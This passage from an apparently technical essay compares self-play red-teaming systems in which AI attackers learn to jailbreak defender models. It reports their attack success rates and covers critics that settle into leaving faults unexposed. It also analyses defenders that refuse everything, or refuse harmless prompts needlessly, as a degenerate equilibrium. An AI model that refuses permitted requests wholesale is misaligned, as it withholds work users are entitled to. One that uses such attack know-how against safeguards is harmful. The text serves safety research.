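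Those studies compare separate models. When a model judges its own work, shared weights may not be the main obstacle, though one might expect them to make the overlap larger still. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* inserted the same errors either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, the models failed on average to correct 64.5% of errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise most of the errors, but they did not use that ability to correct their own answers without the added word.

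In related work on safety training, La Malfa and colleagues compared attacks from Self-RedTeam's shared model with those from an attacker that had its own adapter on a frozen copy of the same base model. The separate attacker wrote longer and more varied prompts, but the two sets of attacks occupied similar regions when mapped by meaning. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the average similarity among attacks was 0.206 for the shared model and 0.210 for the separate attacker. The common base model may limit which attacks either can produce. But both started from the same collection of harmful requests, so their attacks would cover similar subjects anyway.

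### What a critic can add

A critic that shares the generator's representation can still catch some of the generator's mistakes, because its task is different and sometimes much easier. For example, a model may be unable to find the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97. As generator, it might offer 83 and 93. As critic, it only has to multiply those numbers to get 7,719 and see that the answer is wrong. Checking is easier here because the critic starts with a complete answer, which the generator had to produce before it could check it.

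A critic can also spend more computation on the answer. If it reasons in writing, each step becomes part of the text from which the network computes its next features, so two answers that look the same at first may later lead to different features. The critic then relies on $h(q,y,z)$, where $z$ is its own reasoning, instead of $h(q,y)$. Similarly, KataGo lost less often at Go when it searched more positions before each move, but it still lost 72% of its games at ten million positions per move. If a fact about the two medicines can't be derived from the rest of what the network knows, more reasoning won't supply it.

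*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) provides direct evidence that models can criticise their own faults. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, including of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. But the models could often tell that a summary was flawed without stating the flaw in a critique, which is another unused distinction. Opposed rewards could in principle help here, since a critic rewarded for exposing flaws has an incentive to state what it can already detect.

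Some proposals go further and treat shared knowledge as an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training a model by self-play to debate itself before a human judge. Two copies defend different answers and try to expose weak points in each other's case, and the judge picks the winner. The judge may know far less than either debater, and a less knowledgeable opponent could also be easy to fool. A debater with the same knowledge as its opponent is well placed to notice when the opponent leaves out an inconvenient fact. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than refuting one when the debaters are evenly matched.

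This argument and the representability argument are about different kinds of fault. If a debater misleads the judge about something the network knows, its opponent knows it too and has a reason to say so. But if the debater is mistaken because the network lacks the knowledge, the opponent lacks it too. Two copies of the model with the gap in its knowledge of pharmacology could debate the dosage and cost of the two medicines honestly and at length, and neither would tell the judge that the medicines are dangerous together.

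## How the two roles come to leave faults alone

Suppose now that the network has learned that the two medicines are dangerous together and would give the right warning if asked. It may still recommend the pair as generator and never bring it up as critic, round after round. This is accommodation, a stable state in which the roles leave a class of faults unexposed.

Accommodation occurs even though the network has what it needs to expose the fault, which it would lack if none of its features encoded the flaw. It does not require deliberate collusion, in which the critic would recognise a fault and withhold it to protect the generator. Such collusion could not increase the roles' combined reward, which is zero whatever they do.

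At a Nash equilibrium, no other critic could earn more against the same generator. Under accommodation, a critic that would earn more usually exists, but training fails to reach it, so the state is stable without being an equilibrium. If the judge doesn't penalise a fault, however, exposing it earns nothing, and the roles can be at an equilibrium while the fault remains.

### When a soft critic loses reward

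One might object that a critic that spares the generator gives up reward, so training should make it harsher. This is correct when the critic sometimes makes the harsher move and an external judge rewards it. Suppose the critic chooses from a list of moves, and each move $a$ has its own adjustable score $z_a$, which a softmax turns into a probability $\pi(a)$. The policy gradient for that score is

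$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a}=\pi(a)\,\big(R(a)-\bar R\big),$$

where $J$ is the critic's expected reward, $R(a)$ is the move's reward and $\bar R$ is the average over all moves. Say the harsher move earns 1 and every other move earns 0. If the critic makes the harsher move in 10% of rounds, the gradient is 0.09 and the move soon takes over. If the critic makes it once in 100,000 rounds, the gradient is about 0.00001.

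That tiny gradient is an average over infinitely many rounds, but a real run is finite. Self-RedTeam has 26,000 seed prompts and its attacker rewrites half of them, so one pass through the data gives about 13,000 attacks. A kind of attack that the attacker produces on average once in 100,000 tries has only a 12% chance of appearing among them. If it never appears, the run provides no information about how well it would have worked. This problem is somewhat smaller for a language model than for a list of separate moves, because reinforcing one attack also makes similar attacks more likely.

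The judge's rewards matter as much as sampling. If the harsher move earns no more than the average reward, $R(a)-\bar R$ is zero or negative, and the critic will not become harsher however often it samples that move.

Neither problem requires shared weights, but sharing can make the first one worse if the generator's updates happen to lower the probability of the harsher move.

### Refusing everything

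A defender can stay safe from any attack by refusing every request. La Malfa and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, zero or more for a safe one, and exactly zero for any refusal. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts, for which no safe answer scores more than zero, and the defender refuses everything. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. The defender would score zero at best by answering these prompts, and the attacker would still get a refusal and a score of zero if it sent different ones. The equilibrium also satisfies Liu and colleagues' theorem that the defender is always safe at equilibrium, although this defender refuses harmless requests too.

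At the other extreme, the defender is what La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, which responds safely to harmful prompts and answers innocent ones as helpfully as possible. The attacker at this equilibrium also sends only harmful prompts, because an innocent one would earn the defender a positive reward. The average score is again zero, so a useless defender and an ideal one can produce the same record of play.

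A few innocent prompts would give the defender only a weak reason to start answering. For any defender, La Malfa and colleagues prove that

$$|V(\pi_A,\pi_D)-V(\pi_A',\pi_D)|\le 2\,D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_A,\pi_A'),$$

where $V$ is the defender's average reward and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the share of its prompts that the attacker would have to replace to turn one strategy into the other. If 5% of the prompts become innocent, the defender's best average reward rises by at most 0.1. In this game the rise is at most 0.05, because a perfect answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. A defender that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart would risk −1 on the other 95%.

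This result does not depend on weight sharing, since the derivation assumes two separate policies. *Reflections and Fragments* proves a similar result for multi-turn conversations. If the game scores only safety on malicious conversations, a defender that refuses everything always gets the best possible score, so it forms an equilibrium with any attacker.

The remedy is to reward the defender for answering innocent prompts, as Self-RedTeam does. The defender gets $h$ for a harmless answer, plus $r$ for correctly refusing or complying and $-r$ for choosing wrongly. If half the prompts are innocent, a defender that refuses everything averages $h$, while one that always chooses correctly averages $h+r$. Against a defender that always refuses, the attacker gets $-h-r$ for a harmful prompt and $-h+r$ for an innocent one, so it now does better by sending innocent prompts, and refusing everything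 is no longer an equilibrium.

The defender still has reason to be cautious when it is unsure. Suppose it judges a prompt to be innocent with probability $q$, and answering a harmful prompt would produce a harmful answer. Answering earns $(2q-1)(h+r)$ on average and refusing earns $h-(2q-1)r$, so answering is better only if

$$q>\frac{h+r}{h+2r}.$$

If $h$ and $r$ are equal, the defender should answer when its estimated probability that the prompt is innocent is above two-thirds. If $r$ is a quarter of $h$, the threshold rises to five-sixths. If $r=0$, the defender never gains by answering.

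The reward works fairly well in practice. Training lowered the 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model's rate of compliance with innocent prompts written to look harmful from 99.2% to 96.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. A version of the Llama model without private reasoning complied with only 52.8%, but it also lacked the extra training on ordinary conversations, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

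Separate adapters don't prevent needless refusals either. In *Reflections and Fragments*, training the defender raised refusals of benign WildJailbreak prompts from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that colliding gradients make a shared model refuse more. They tested this on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound unsafe. At 3 billion parameters, the shared model complied with 93.2% of the prompts and the defender with its own adapter complied with 95.2%, a difference of five prompts. At 14 billion, both complied with 96.8%. At 7 billion, the shared model complied with one more prompt in the main results, but another table in the same paper gives the separate defender a higher score. These results are little evidence that sharing weights makes a model refuse more.

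### A shrinking range of attacks

A critic can also settle on a few moves that work and stop trying others. Suppose attack A makes up 90% of an attacker's output and attack B makes up 1%. Both always succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other 9% of attacks fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.91, so the gradient is $0.9\times0.09=0.081$ for A's score and $0.01\times0.09=0.0009$ for B's. A's score rises 90 times as fast, even though B works equally well. If the defender later learns to block A, B becomes the better attack, but by then B may be too rare for the attacker to sample.

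La Malfa and colleagues compared shared and separate attackers at three model sizes. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the attacks have more short word sequences in common.

| Model size | Average length, shared (tokens) | Average length, separate (tokens) | Self-BLEU, shared | Self-BLEU, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 59 | 233 | 0.785 | 0.714 |
| 7 billion | 90 | 251 | 0.670 | 0.646 |
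| 14 billion | 122 | 136 | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The separate attackers tended to place a request in an invented scenario, while the shared attackers usually reworded it directly. The difference in length between their attacks had almost disappeared at 14 billion parameters. Similarity in meaning showed no consistent pattern. The separate attacks were more alike than the shared ones at 3 billion parameters (0.310 against 0.281) but less alike at 7 billion (0.201 against 0.242).

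The two systems also differ in more than weight sharing. They train different numbers of weights, and nearly all the shared attacks at 7 and 14 billion parameters came with private reasoning, while only 19% and 25% of the separate ones did. Some of the extra length at 3 billion parameters was clutter, such as leftover references to an "original prompt".

An attacker with its own weights can become even less varied than one that shares weights with the defender. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate attacker against a fixed defender, its effective number of strategies was 1.9, compared with 4.6 under self-play. Its attacks were also more predictable under the base model, with a perplexity of 8.6 compared with 24.7.

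The narrowing can happen whenever training reinforces what already works, so weight sharing doesn't cause it, though sharing may make it stronger, particularly in small models. A clean test would train two attackers with the same number of trainable weights against learning defenders, with only one attacker sharing weights with its defender.

### Drift towards unrealistic faults

A critic may also keep finding new faults that have less and less to do with those that matter outside the game. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both to write bugs and to fix them. The bug-writer, which has the critic role, edits a correct program so that it still runs but fails at least one unit test, an automatic check of the program's behaviour. The fixer, which has the generator role, then tries to repair the broken program, given the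 test output.

For each programming task, the model writes four bugs and tries to fix each valid one four times. The fixer earns 1 for a program that passes all the tests. The bug-writer earns 1 if one to three of the four attempts succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid. These rewards aren't zero-sum, because the bug-writer earns as much for a bug the fixer repairs three times as for one it repairs once.

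Within the game, training appeared to work. Later versions of the bug-writer produced bugs that were harder for a fixed version of the fixer, and later versions of the fixer did better on bugs from a fixed version of the bug-writer. But on realistic bugs, the fixer improved early in training and then got worse, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. The bug-writer has no incentive to keep its bugs realistic, because unit tests can establish that an edit breaks a program but not that a programmer would ever have made that mistake.

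Choi and colleagues tested the fixer on 127 new tasks, each with bugs from four sources. People wrote the first set of bugs, with mistakes such as wrong constants and missed edge cases. People made the second set by editing faulty programs written by a language model. The last two sets contain the unedited mistakes of Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the percentage of bugs the fixer repaired.

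| Experiment | Training | Weights | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | – | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Main | Self-play | Shared | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Main | Anchored self-play | Shared | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Weight comparison | Self-play | Shared | 31.7 | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 20.9 |
| Weight comparison | Self-play | Separate | 28.5 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
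| Weight comparison | Anchored self-play | Shared | 64.2 | 37.0 | 18.9 | 22.0 | 35.5 |
| Weight comparison | Anchored self-play | Separate | 61.5 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 34.8 |

Shared self-play repaired more human bugs than the untrained model in the main experiment, but barely half as many in the weight comparison. Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since performance rose and then fell during training, the two results may come from different stopping points. With another base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, self-play reduced the repair rate on human bugs only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and raised the rate on DebugBench, an outside collection of bugs, from 55.0% to 58.7%. The training curves do show drift, but its effect on the final repair rate varies a lot.

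Anchoring ties training to 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. Some of the fixer's training rounds use a reference bug in place of a generated one. The bug-writer also gets a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent edits did. In the main experiment, reference bugs alone raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 29.5%, the bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%. Most of the gain was on the two language models' mistakes, and the repair rate for human bugs rose by only 1.3 points. The reference bugs resemble the test bugs by design, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar bugs.

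Giving the two roles separate weights did not remove the drift, and it did slightly worse on human-written bugs, with or without anchoring. Choi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a reward based only on unit tests, and weight sharing looks incidental. Strictly opposed rewards probably wouldn't help either, since the bug-writer would get the most reward for bugs the fixer can't repair at all, and these need not be realistic.

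### Hiding from a critic in training

Older research shows how a network can defeat the critic it trains with and still have the fault. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to remove demographic information about tweet writers from a network's internal representation. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used these numbers for a main task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary used them to try to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording.

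The adversary was trained to predict the attribute, and the encoder was trained to make it fail while keeping the main task possible. A gradient-reversal layer between them let both train in one pass. The layer passed the encoder's output to the adversary unchanged but multiplied the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so the encoder moved in the direction that increased the adversary's error.

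In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, when guessing would give 50%, so the method seemed to work. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same architecture and data as the adversary, and it reached 56.0%. In the other tasks, the adversary was also near chance, and a new classifier again did better.

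| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. A stronger adversary helped only partly. In the sentiment task, the new classifier's accuracy was 57.4% with two adversaries at once and 54.8% with five. Ten made the main task impossible to train. Restarting the adversary at intervals didn't help.

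A small model shows how an adversary can fail while the information is still there. Let the attribute be $t=1$ or $t=-1$, let the encoder output $ut$, and let the adversary guess the sign of $vut$. The adversary is right whenever $uv$ is positive. If it trains to raise $uv$ while the encoder trains to lower it, steps of size $s$ give

$$v\leftarrow v+s\,u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-s\,v,$$

which is the same circling motion as in matching pennies with two coins. The product $uv$ is positive half the time and negative the other half, so the adversary's accuracy averages 50%. Yet $u$ is almost never zero, and a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder could recover the attribute every time. Elazar and Goldberg didn't test whether this was what happened in their network, and the real effect was much weaker.

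A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), found that some of the recovered information had little practical meaning. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers on other data. For gender, accuracy after adversarial training was 53.7% on new authors from the same collection, 50.7% on another set of tweets, and about chance on blogs and reviews. The age classifier also failed on reviews, though it reached 55.1% on blogs. Most of what these classifiers had learned was specific to the original sample. This was also true when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so there may have been little general bias to remove.

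Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which is much more strongly connected to wording in this data. Their result also does not make the adversary's score reliable, since a classifier of the same design did better on the same data. But anyone using a new critic to look for hidden faults should check that they also occur in new data.

The adversary here had its own weights, but its input came from the encoder that was training against it. The small model doesn't need shared weights, so sharing isn't the basic cause. Sharing could strengthen the effect if training the generator also changes the features the critic relies on. Self-play with policy gradients is less direct than gradient reversal, because the generator's own-role gradient rewards only better text, and any damage to the critic's features would be a side effect.

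### What a steady win rate leaves open

If the defender wins 98% of rounds and the figure stays there, it may be robust or the attacker may have stopped looking in the right places. Let $a_k$ be the share of attacks of kind $k$ and $f_k$ the chance that such an attack succeeds. The attacker's success rate in the game is

$$\sum_k a_k f_k .$$

A weakness that the attacker never tries has $a_k=0$ and doesn't affect the total, however large $f_k$ is. Suppose ordinary attacks succeed 2% of the time and a rare kind succeeds 80% of the time, but the attacker uses the rare kind only once in 1,000 rounds. Its overall success rate is 2.08%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the 2.00% it would have if the defender had no special weakness to the rare kind. An attacker that used the rare kind half the time would succeed in 41% of rounds. Tracking changes in the win rate doesn't help much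 either, because the interference between the roles cancels out of the game score to first order.

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam's defender avoided harmful answers in nearly 100% of training rounds, and take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe equilibrium. Attacks from outside the training succeeded far more often. An automated method that plans multi-turn attacks succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the Qwen model. These rates partly reflect a different task, since the defenders had never trained on multi-turn conversations. But a single-turn method also succeeded 45.2% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter model and 10.5% against the 14-billion one.

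Two defenders can have similar scores in training and differ outside it. Like the self-play defender, a defender trained only on fixed prompts became almost perfectly harmless in training. But when both had 14 billion parameters and the same extra training on ordinary conversations, the fixed-prompt defender gave harmful answers to 50.5% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 37.2% for the self-play defender.

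Testing the old critic and a new one against the same frozen generator would distinguish accommodation from robustness. In safety training, developers would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker would have its own weights but the same starting model, seed prompts, judge and amount of training as the old one. Developers would then test both attackers on new seeds. If the old attacker succeeds 2% of the time and the new one 41%, the old one was leaving faults alone. If both succeed about 2% of the time, the defender is robust at least to attackers of this kind.

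A small gap proves little, because a frozen defender is an easier target than one that keeps learning. If the new attacker also fails, the reason may be that it started from the same model and lacks the same knowledge. The test can still reveal faults that a win rate can't. KataGo wins 50% of its games against itself however badly it misjudges rings, and it took a new attacker to expose the mistake.

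## What separate weights restore and what they leave coupled

If shared weights make an attacker weak, an attacker with its own weights should find more faults, and the defender that trains against it should become safer. Several research groups have built systems with separate weights, and three of them compared theirs with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. These comparisons can test how much sharing matters, but only to the extent that the systems are otherwise alike.

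### One frozen model with two adapters

The closest match to Self-RedTeam is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which La Malfa and colleagues adapted from Self-RedTeam's code. (It is unrelated to the anchored self-play that Choi and colleagues used for code repair.) The base model's weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and training changes only two separate adapters, $\phi_A$ for the attacker and $\phi_D$ for the defender. An adapter of rank $r$ replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+UV$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ only $r$ rows. Ranks of 16 and 32 added about 1% to 3% to the number of weights. ABS used the same role prompts, seed prompts and judge as Self-RedTeam.

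With this design the cross-role term is exactly zero. If we list all the trainable weights as one vector $(\phi_A,\phi_D)$, the defender's own-role gradient has zeros in the attacker's positions and the attacker's has zeros in the defender's:

$$g\cdot c=(0,\,g_D)\cdot(c_A,\,0)=0 .$$

This holds at every step, for any texts and rewards. The roles don't interfere under Adam either, because no weight is updated by both. But the conflict measured on shared weights was small, with a cosine of roughly −0.01 to −0.06, so removing it may not change much.

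The table gives the results for the defenders, in per cent. The first five rows are rates of harmful answers, so lower is better. The last two are rates at which the model resisted harmful requests, so higher is better.

| Test | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
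| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| DAN | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 65.5 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 55.9 | 66.9 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 70.1 | 74.8 |

At 3 billion parameters, the separate adapters did better than the shared model on all seven tests. At 7 billion, each system did better on three tests, and they tied on HarmBench. At 14 billion, the shared model did better on five tests, though by only half a point on XSTest, and did worse on DAN and StrongREJECT. On WildGuardTest's plain requests, the 14-billion-parameter ABS defender did slightly worse than the untrained model, which gave harmful answers to 1.7% of them.

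The advantage may disappear as models grow because large networks have room for both roles, or for reasons that have little to do with roles. Self-RedTeam trains all of a model's weights, and at 3 billion parameters this lowered the model's average on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1% and its score on commonsense questions from 69.9% to 50.3%. The ABS model averaged 73.8% on the reasoning tests. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting during full fine-tuning. At 14 billion parameters, neither method caused such a drop, and the shared model did better on most of the safety tests.

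### Stronger attackers

The attacker results favour separation more clearly. La Malfa and colleagues tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender's answers gave real help.

| Attacker | Defender | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Untrained base model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate | Untrained base model | 35% | 24% |
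| Shared | Separate | 6% | 6% |
| Separate | Shared | 17% | 18% |

With 100 prompts each, the 95% interval is about 5 to 29 points for the 17-point gap against the 3-billion-parameter base model, and about 5 to 25 points for the 15-point gap at 7 billion. The gaps are probably not due to chance in which prompts were chosen.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because both players change. A success rate of 17% versus 6% could mean that the separate attacker is stronger, that the shared defender is weaker, or both. At 7 billion parameters, the separate attacker succeeded 24% of the time against the base model and 18% against the shared defender, a drop of a quarter. The shared attacker's success rate fell by a third, from 9% against the base model to 6% against the separate defender. So the two defenders gave roughly similar protection, and most of the gap seems to come from the attackers.

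It is unclear why the shared attackers were weaker. GPT-5.4 also analyzed the attacks. It observed that the 3-billion-parameter shared attacker often wrote instructions for improving a prompt instead of an attack, and it attributed part of the gap to this failure at the basic task. A model that has lost much of its general ability might behave this way. The 7-billion-parameter shared attacker usually wrote coherent attacks, but they were short and their purpose was too obvious. That is closer to what one would expect if defensive training had softened the attacker, although full fine-tuning could also have produced it.

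### Two full models

Other systems train two complete models instead of using adapters. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that opposed objectives on one set of parameters inevitably produce gradient conflict. Its attacker and defender take turns, with one frozen for 15 steps while the other learns. Training one model leaves the frozen one unchanged, unlike in the coin network, where both roles share a weight.

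The 7-billion-parameter MAGIC defender gave harmful answers to 2.3% of WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam and 36.5% for the untrained model. That is a much larger difference than ABS achieved. However, Wen and colleagues also trained several variants of their own system, and those results make it hard to attribute the difference to the separate weights.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Compliance, innocent prompts written to look harmful | Compliance, XSTest harmless prompts |
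|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| MAGIC | 2.3% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| MAGIC, attacker without supervised training | 0.1% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| MAGIC, attacker never updated | 1.2% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Defender alone, no attacker | 0.0% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| MAGIC, defender reasons before answering | 10.7% | 80.8% | 65.2% |

A defender trained without an attacker gave no harmful answers on this test, so a near-zero rate doesn't require a separate attacker. But this defender isn't a good model, because it achieved that rate partly by refusing half of the innocent prompts that looked harmful. MAGIC is distinctive because it combines a low rate with few needless refusals.

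Before self-play begins, MAGIC's attacker trains on thousands of example attacks in 20 rewriting styles, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Self-RedTeam's attacker gets no comparable preparation. Without this training, MAGIC's defender gave fewer harmful answers but refused more innocent prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that a capable attacker can make innocent requests look convincingly harmful, which forces the defender to distinguish them from requests that really are harmful.

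The bottom row of the table points to another difference. Self-RedTeam's defender reasons privately before it answers, while MAGIC's doesn't. When MAGIC's defender had to reason in the required format, its harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 10.7%, although the roles' weights were arranged as before.

MAGIC's improvement over Self-RedTeam is real but probably smaller than the headline figure. The classifier that scored the finished models, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. When GPT-4o judged responses to HarmBench requests rewritten by five automated attack methods, MAGIC still beat Self-RedTeam by about 4 to 12 points at 7 billion parameters.

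### AdvGame and its variants

Paulus and colleagues, who call their system AdvGame, worry that gradients leak between roles. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is necessarily unsafe as a defender, which would be a reason to separate the roles regardless of training dynamics. A developer who releases a shared model releases its attacker too, whereas one with two models can keep the attacker private. "Necessarily" may be too strong, since a model could learn to take the attacker's role only under conditions the developer controls, but the concern is reasonable.

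Separate models also let the roles start from different weights. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues started their attacker from a version with the safety training removed. It would be hard to do this with a shared model that is being trained to be safe.

AdvGame changes the rewards as well. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring each. The attacker wins if the defender complies when the seed is harmful or deflects when the seed is innocent. Nonsense from the defender therefore earns the attacker nothing. In the main version, slowly moving averages of the two models produce the training texts, which makes learning steadier.

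The table below shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that GPT-4o judged harmful. Each of the last three rows is the main version with one change.

| System | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Separate | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, main version | Separate | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
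| Attacker learns only the format | Separate | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers singly | Separate | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaged models | Separate | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Paulus and colleagues describe the GRPO version as the closest to Self-RedTeam, with separate weights and a non-zero-sum reward as the major differences. It outperformed Self-RedTeam by 2 points on HarmBench, 5 on DAN and 19 on WildJailbreak. Some of that improvement may well come from the separate weights, but the reward could also explain it.

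The version without averaged models had two full models and no cross-role gradient, yet it did worse than the shared model on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Removing the averaging worsened the WildJailbreak result by 41 points, about twice the gap between Self-RedTeam and its closest counterpart with separate weights. Choices unrelated to sharing can apparently have a much larger effect than sharing does.

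### One attacker and many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red departs furthest from the weight-sharing design. Its attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a population of defenders. *GPT-Red* explains the population as a way to get more varied attacks and does not mention gradient conflict. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks, even though the two models had separate weights. When there are many defenders, each robust to different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weaknesses.

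A demonstration with nine frozen defenders supports this explanation. When the researchers tried attacks that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight, many failed. The attacker had adapted its methods to the defender it had faced. In other runs, where only the attacker learned, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more prone to repeat itself. A changing and varied set of opponents apparently kept an attacker's search broad, which having its own weights did not do.

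### An experiment that varies only the sharing

Three of these projects tested Self-RedTeam at 7 billion parameters on the adversarial prompts of WildGuardTest. Put side by side, their rates of harmful answers look like this:

| Separate system | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | Separate system's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| MAGIC | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| AdvGame | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |

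ABS, which changed the least besides separating the weights, gained about one point over Self-RedTeam, and the two systems that changed much more gained over 20. The one-point gain may understate the benefit of separate weights, because ABS trains only small adapters, which could limit how much its defender learns. The other changes may therefore not account for all of the larger gains.

On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, published rates for Self-RedTeam at 14 billion parameters include 37.2%, 40.2% and 66.1%. The figures for the untrained model also differ by almost 11 points between projects, which shows that results depend heavily on the judge and the test settings, so only comparisons within one project are worth much.

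A clean test would hold everything fixed except the sharing. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(m+n)$ trainable weights, so two adapters of rank 16 have $32(m+n)$ between them, exactly as many as one adapter of rank 32. One could therefore train three systems on the same frozen model:

| System | Total trainable weights | Trainable weights each role can use |
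|---|---|---|
| Two adapters of rank 16, one per role | $32(m+n)$ | $16(m+n)$ |
| One shared adapter of rank 32 | $32(m+n)$ | $32(m+n)$ |
| One shared adapter of rank 16 | $16(m+n)$ | $16(m+n)$ |

Both shared versions are needed because neither matches the separate system in both columns. If the separate adapters beat both, sharing itself is the likely cause of the difference. If they beat only the smaller shared adapter, their extra capacity may explain the difference. All runs would have to use the same seeds, judge, rewards, optimiser and number of steps, and every attacker should face every defender, including the one it trained with.

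The test would also need more data than the existing ones. Estimating a difference between two success rates near 17% to within 3 points takes about 1,200 prompts per attacker instead of 100. Each system would also need several complete runs, because the outcome of a single run depends heavily on its settings. In ABS at 3 billion parameters, the defender's rate on WildGuardTest was 19.6% with rank 16 and 12.2% with rank 32 after the same 100 steps. That gap is larger than the gap between the rank-16 defender and Self-RedTeam.

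A further run could separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of the attacks. It would train a defender with its own weights on a recording of every attack from the shared run. This defender would get the same inputs in the same order as the shared one, but the attacker's training would not change its weights. Any consistent difference between the two defenders would come from the attacker's changes to the shared weights.

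ABS, MAGIC, AdvGame and GPT-Red do not answer this question. Choi and colleagues' code-repair comparison came closer to answering it. The version with shared weights did slightly better, even though the version with separate weights had two full sets to train. But the rewards in that comparison weren't opposed, so the result may not carry over to a zero-sum game.

### The opponent still writes the training data

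Even with separate weights, each role learns from what the other produces. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge this and call the remaining dependence purely distributional. Their appendix writes it as $\partial\phi_D/\partial\phi_A=0$, meaning that the defender's weights are not a function of the attacker's. That is true of the weights before a training step. After a step of size $\eta$ they are

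$$\phi_D^{+}=\phi_D+\eta\,g_D(\phi_A,\phi_D),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\phi_D^{+}}{\partial\phi_A}=\eta\,\frac{\partial g_D}{\partial\phi_A},$$

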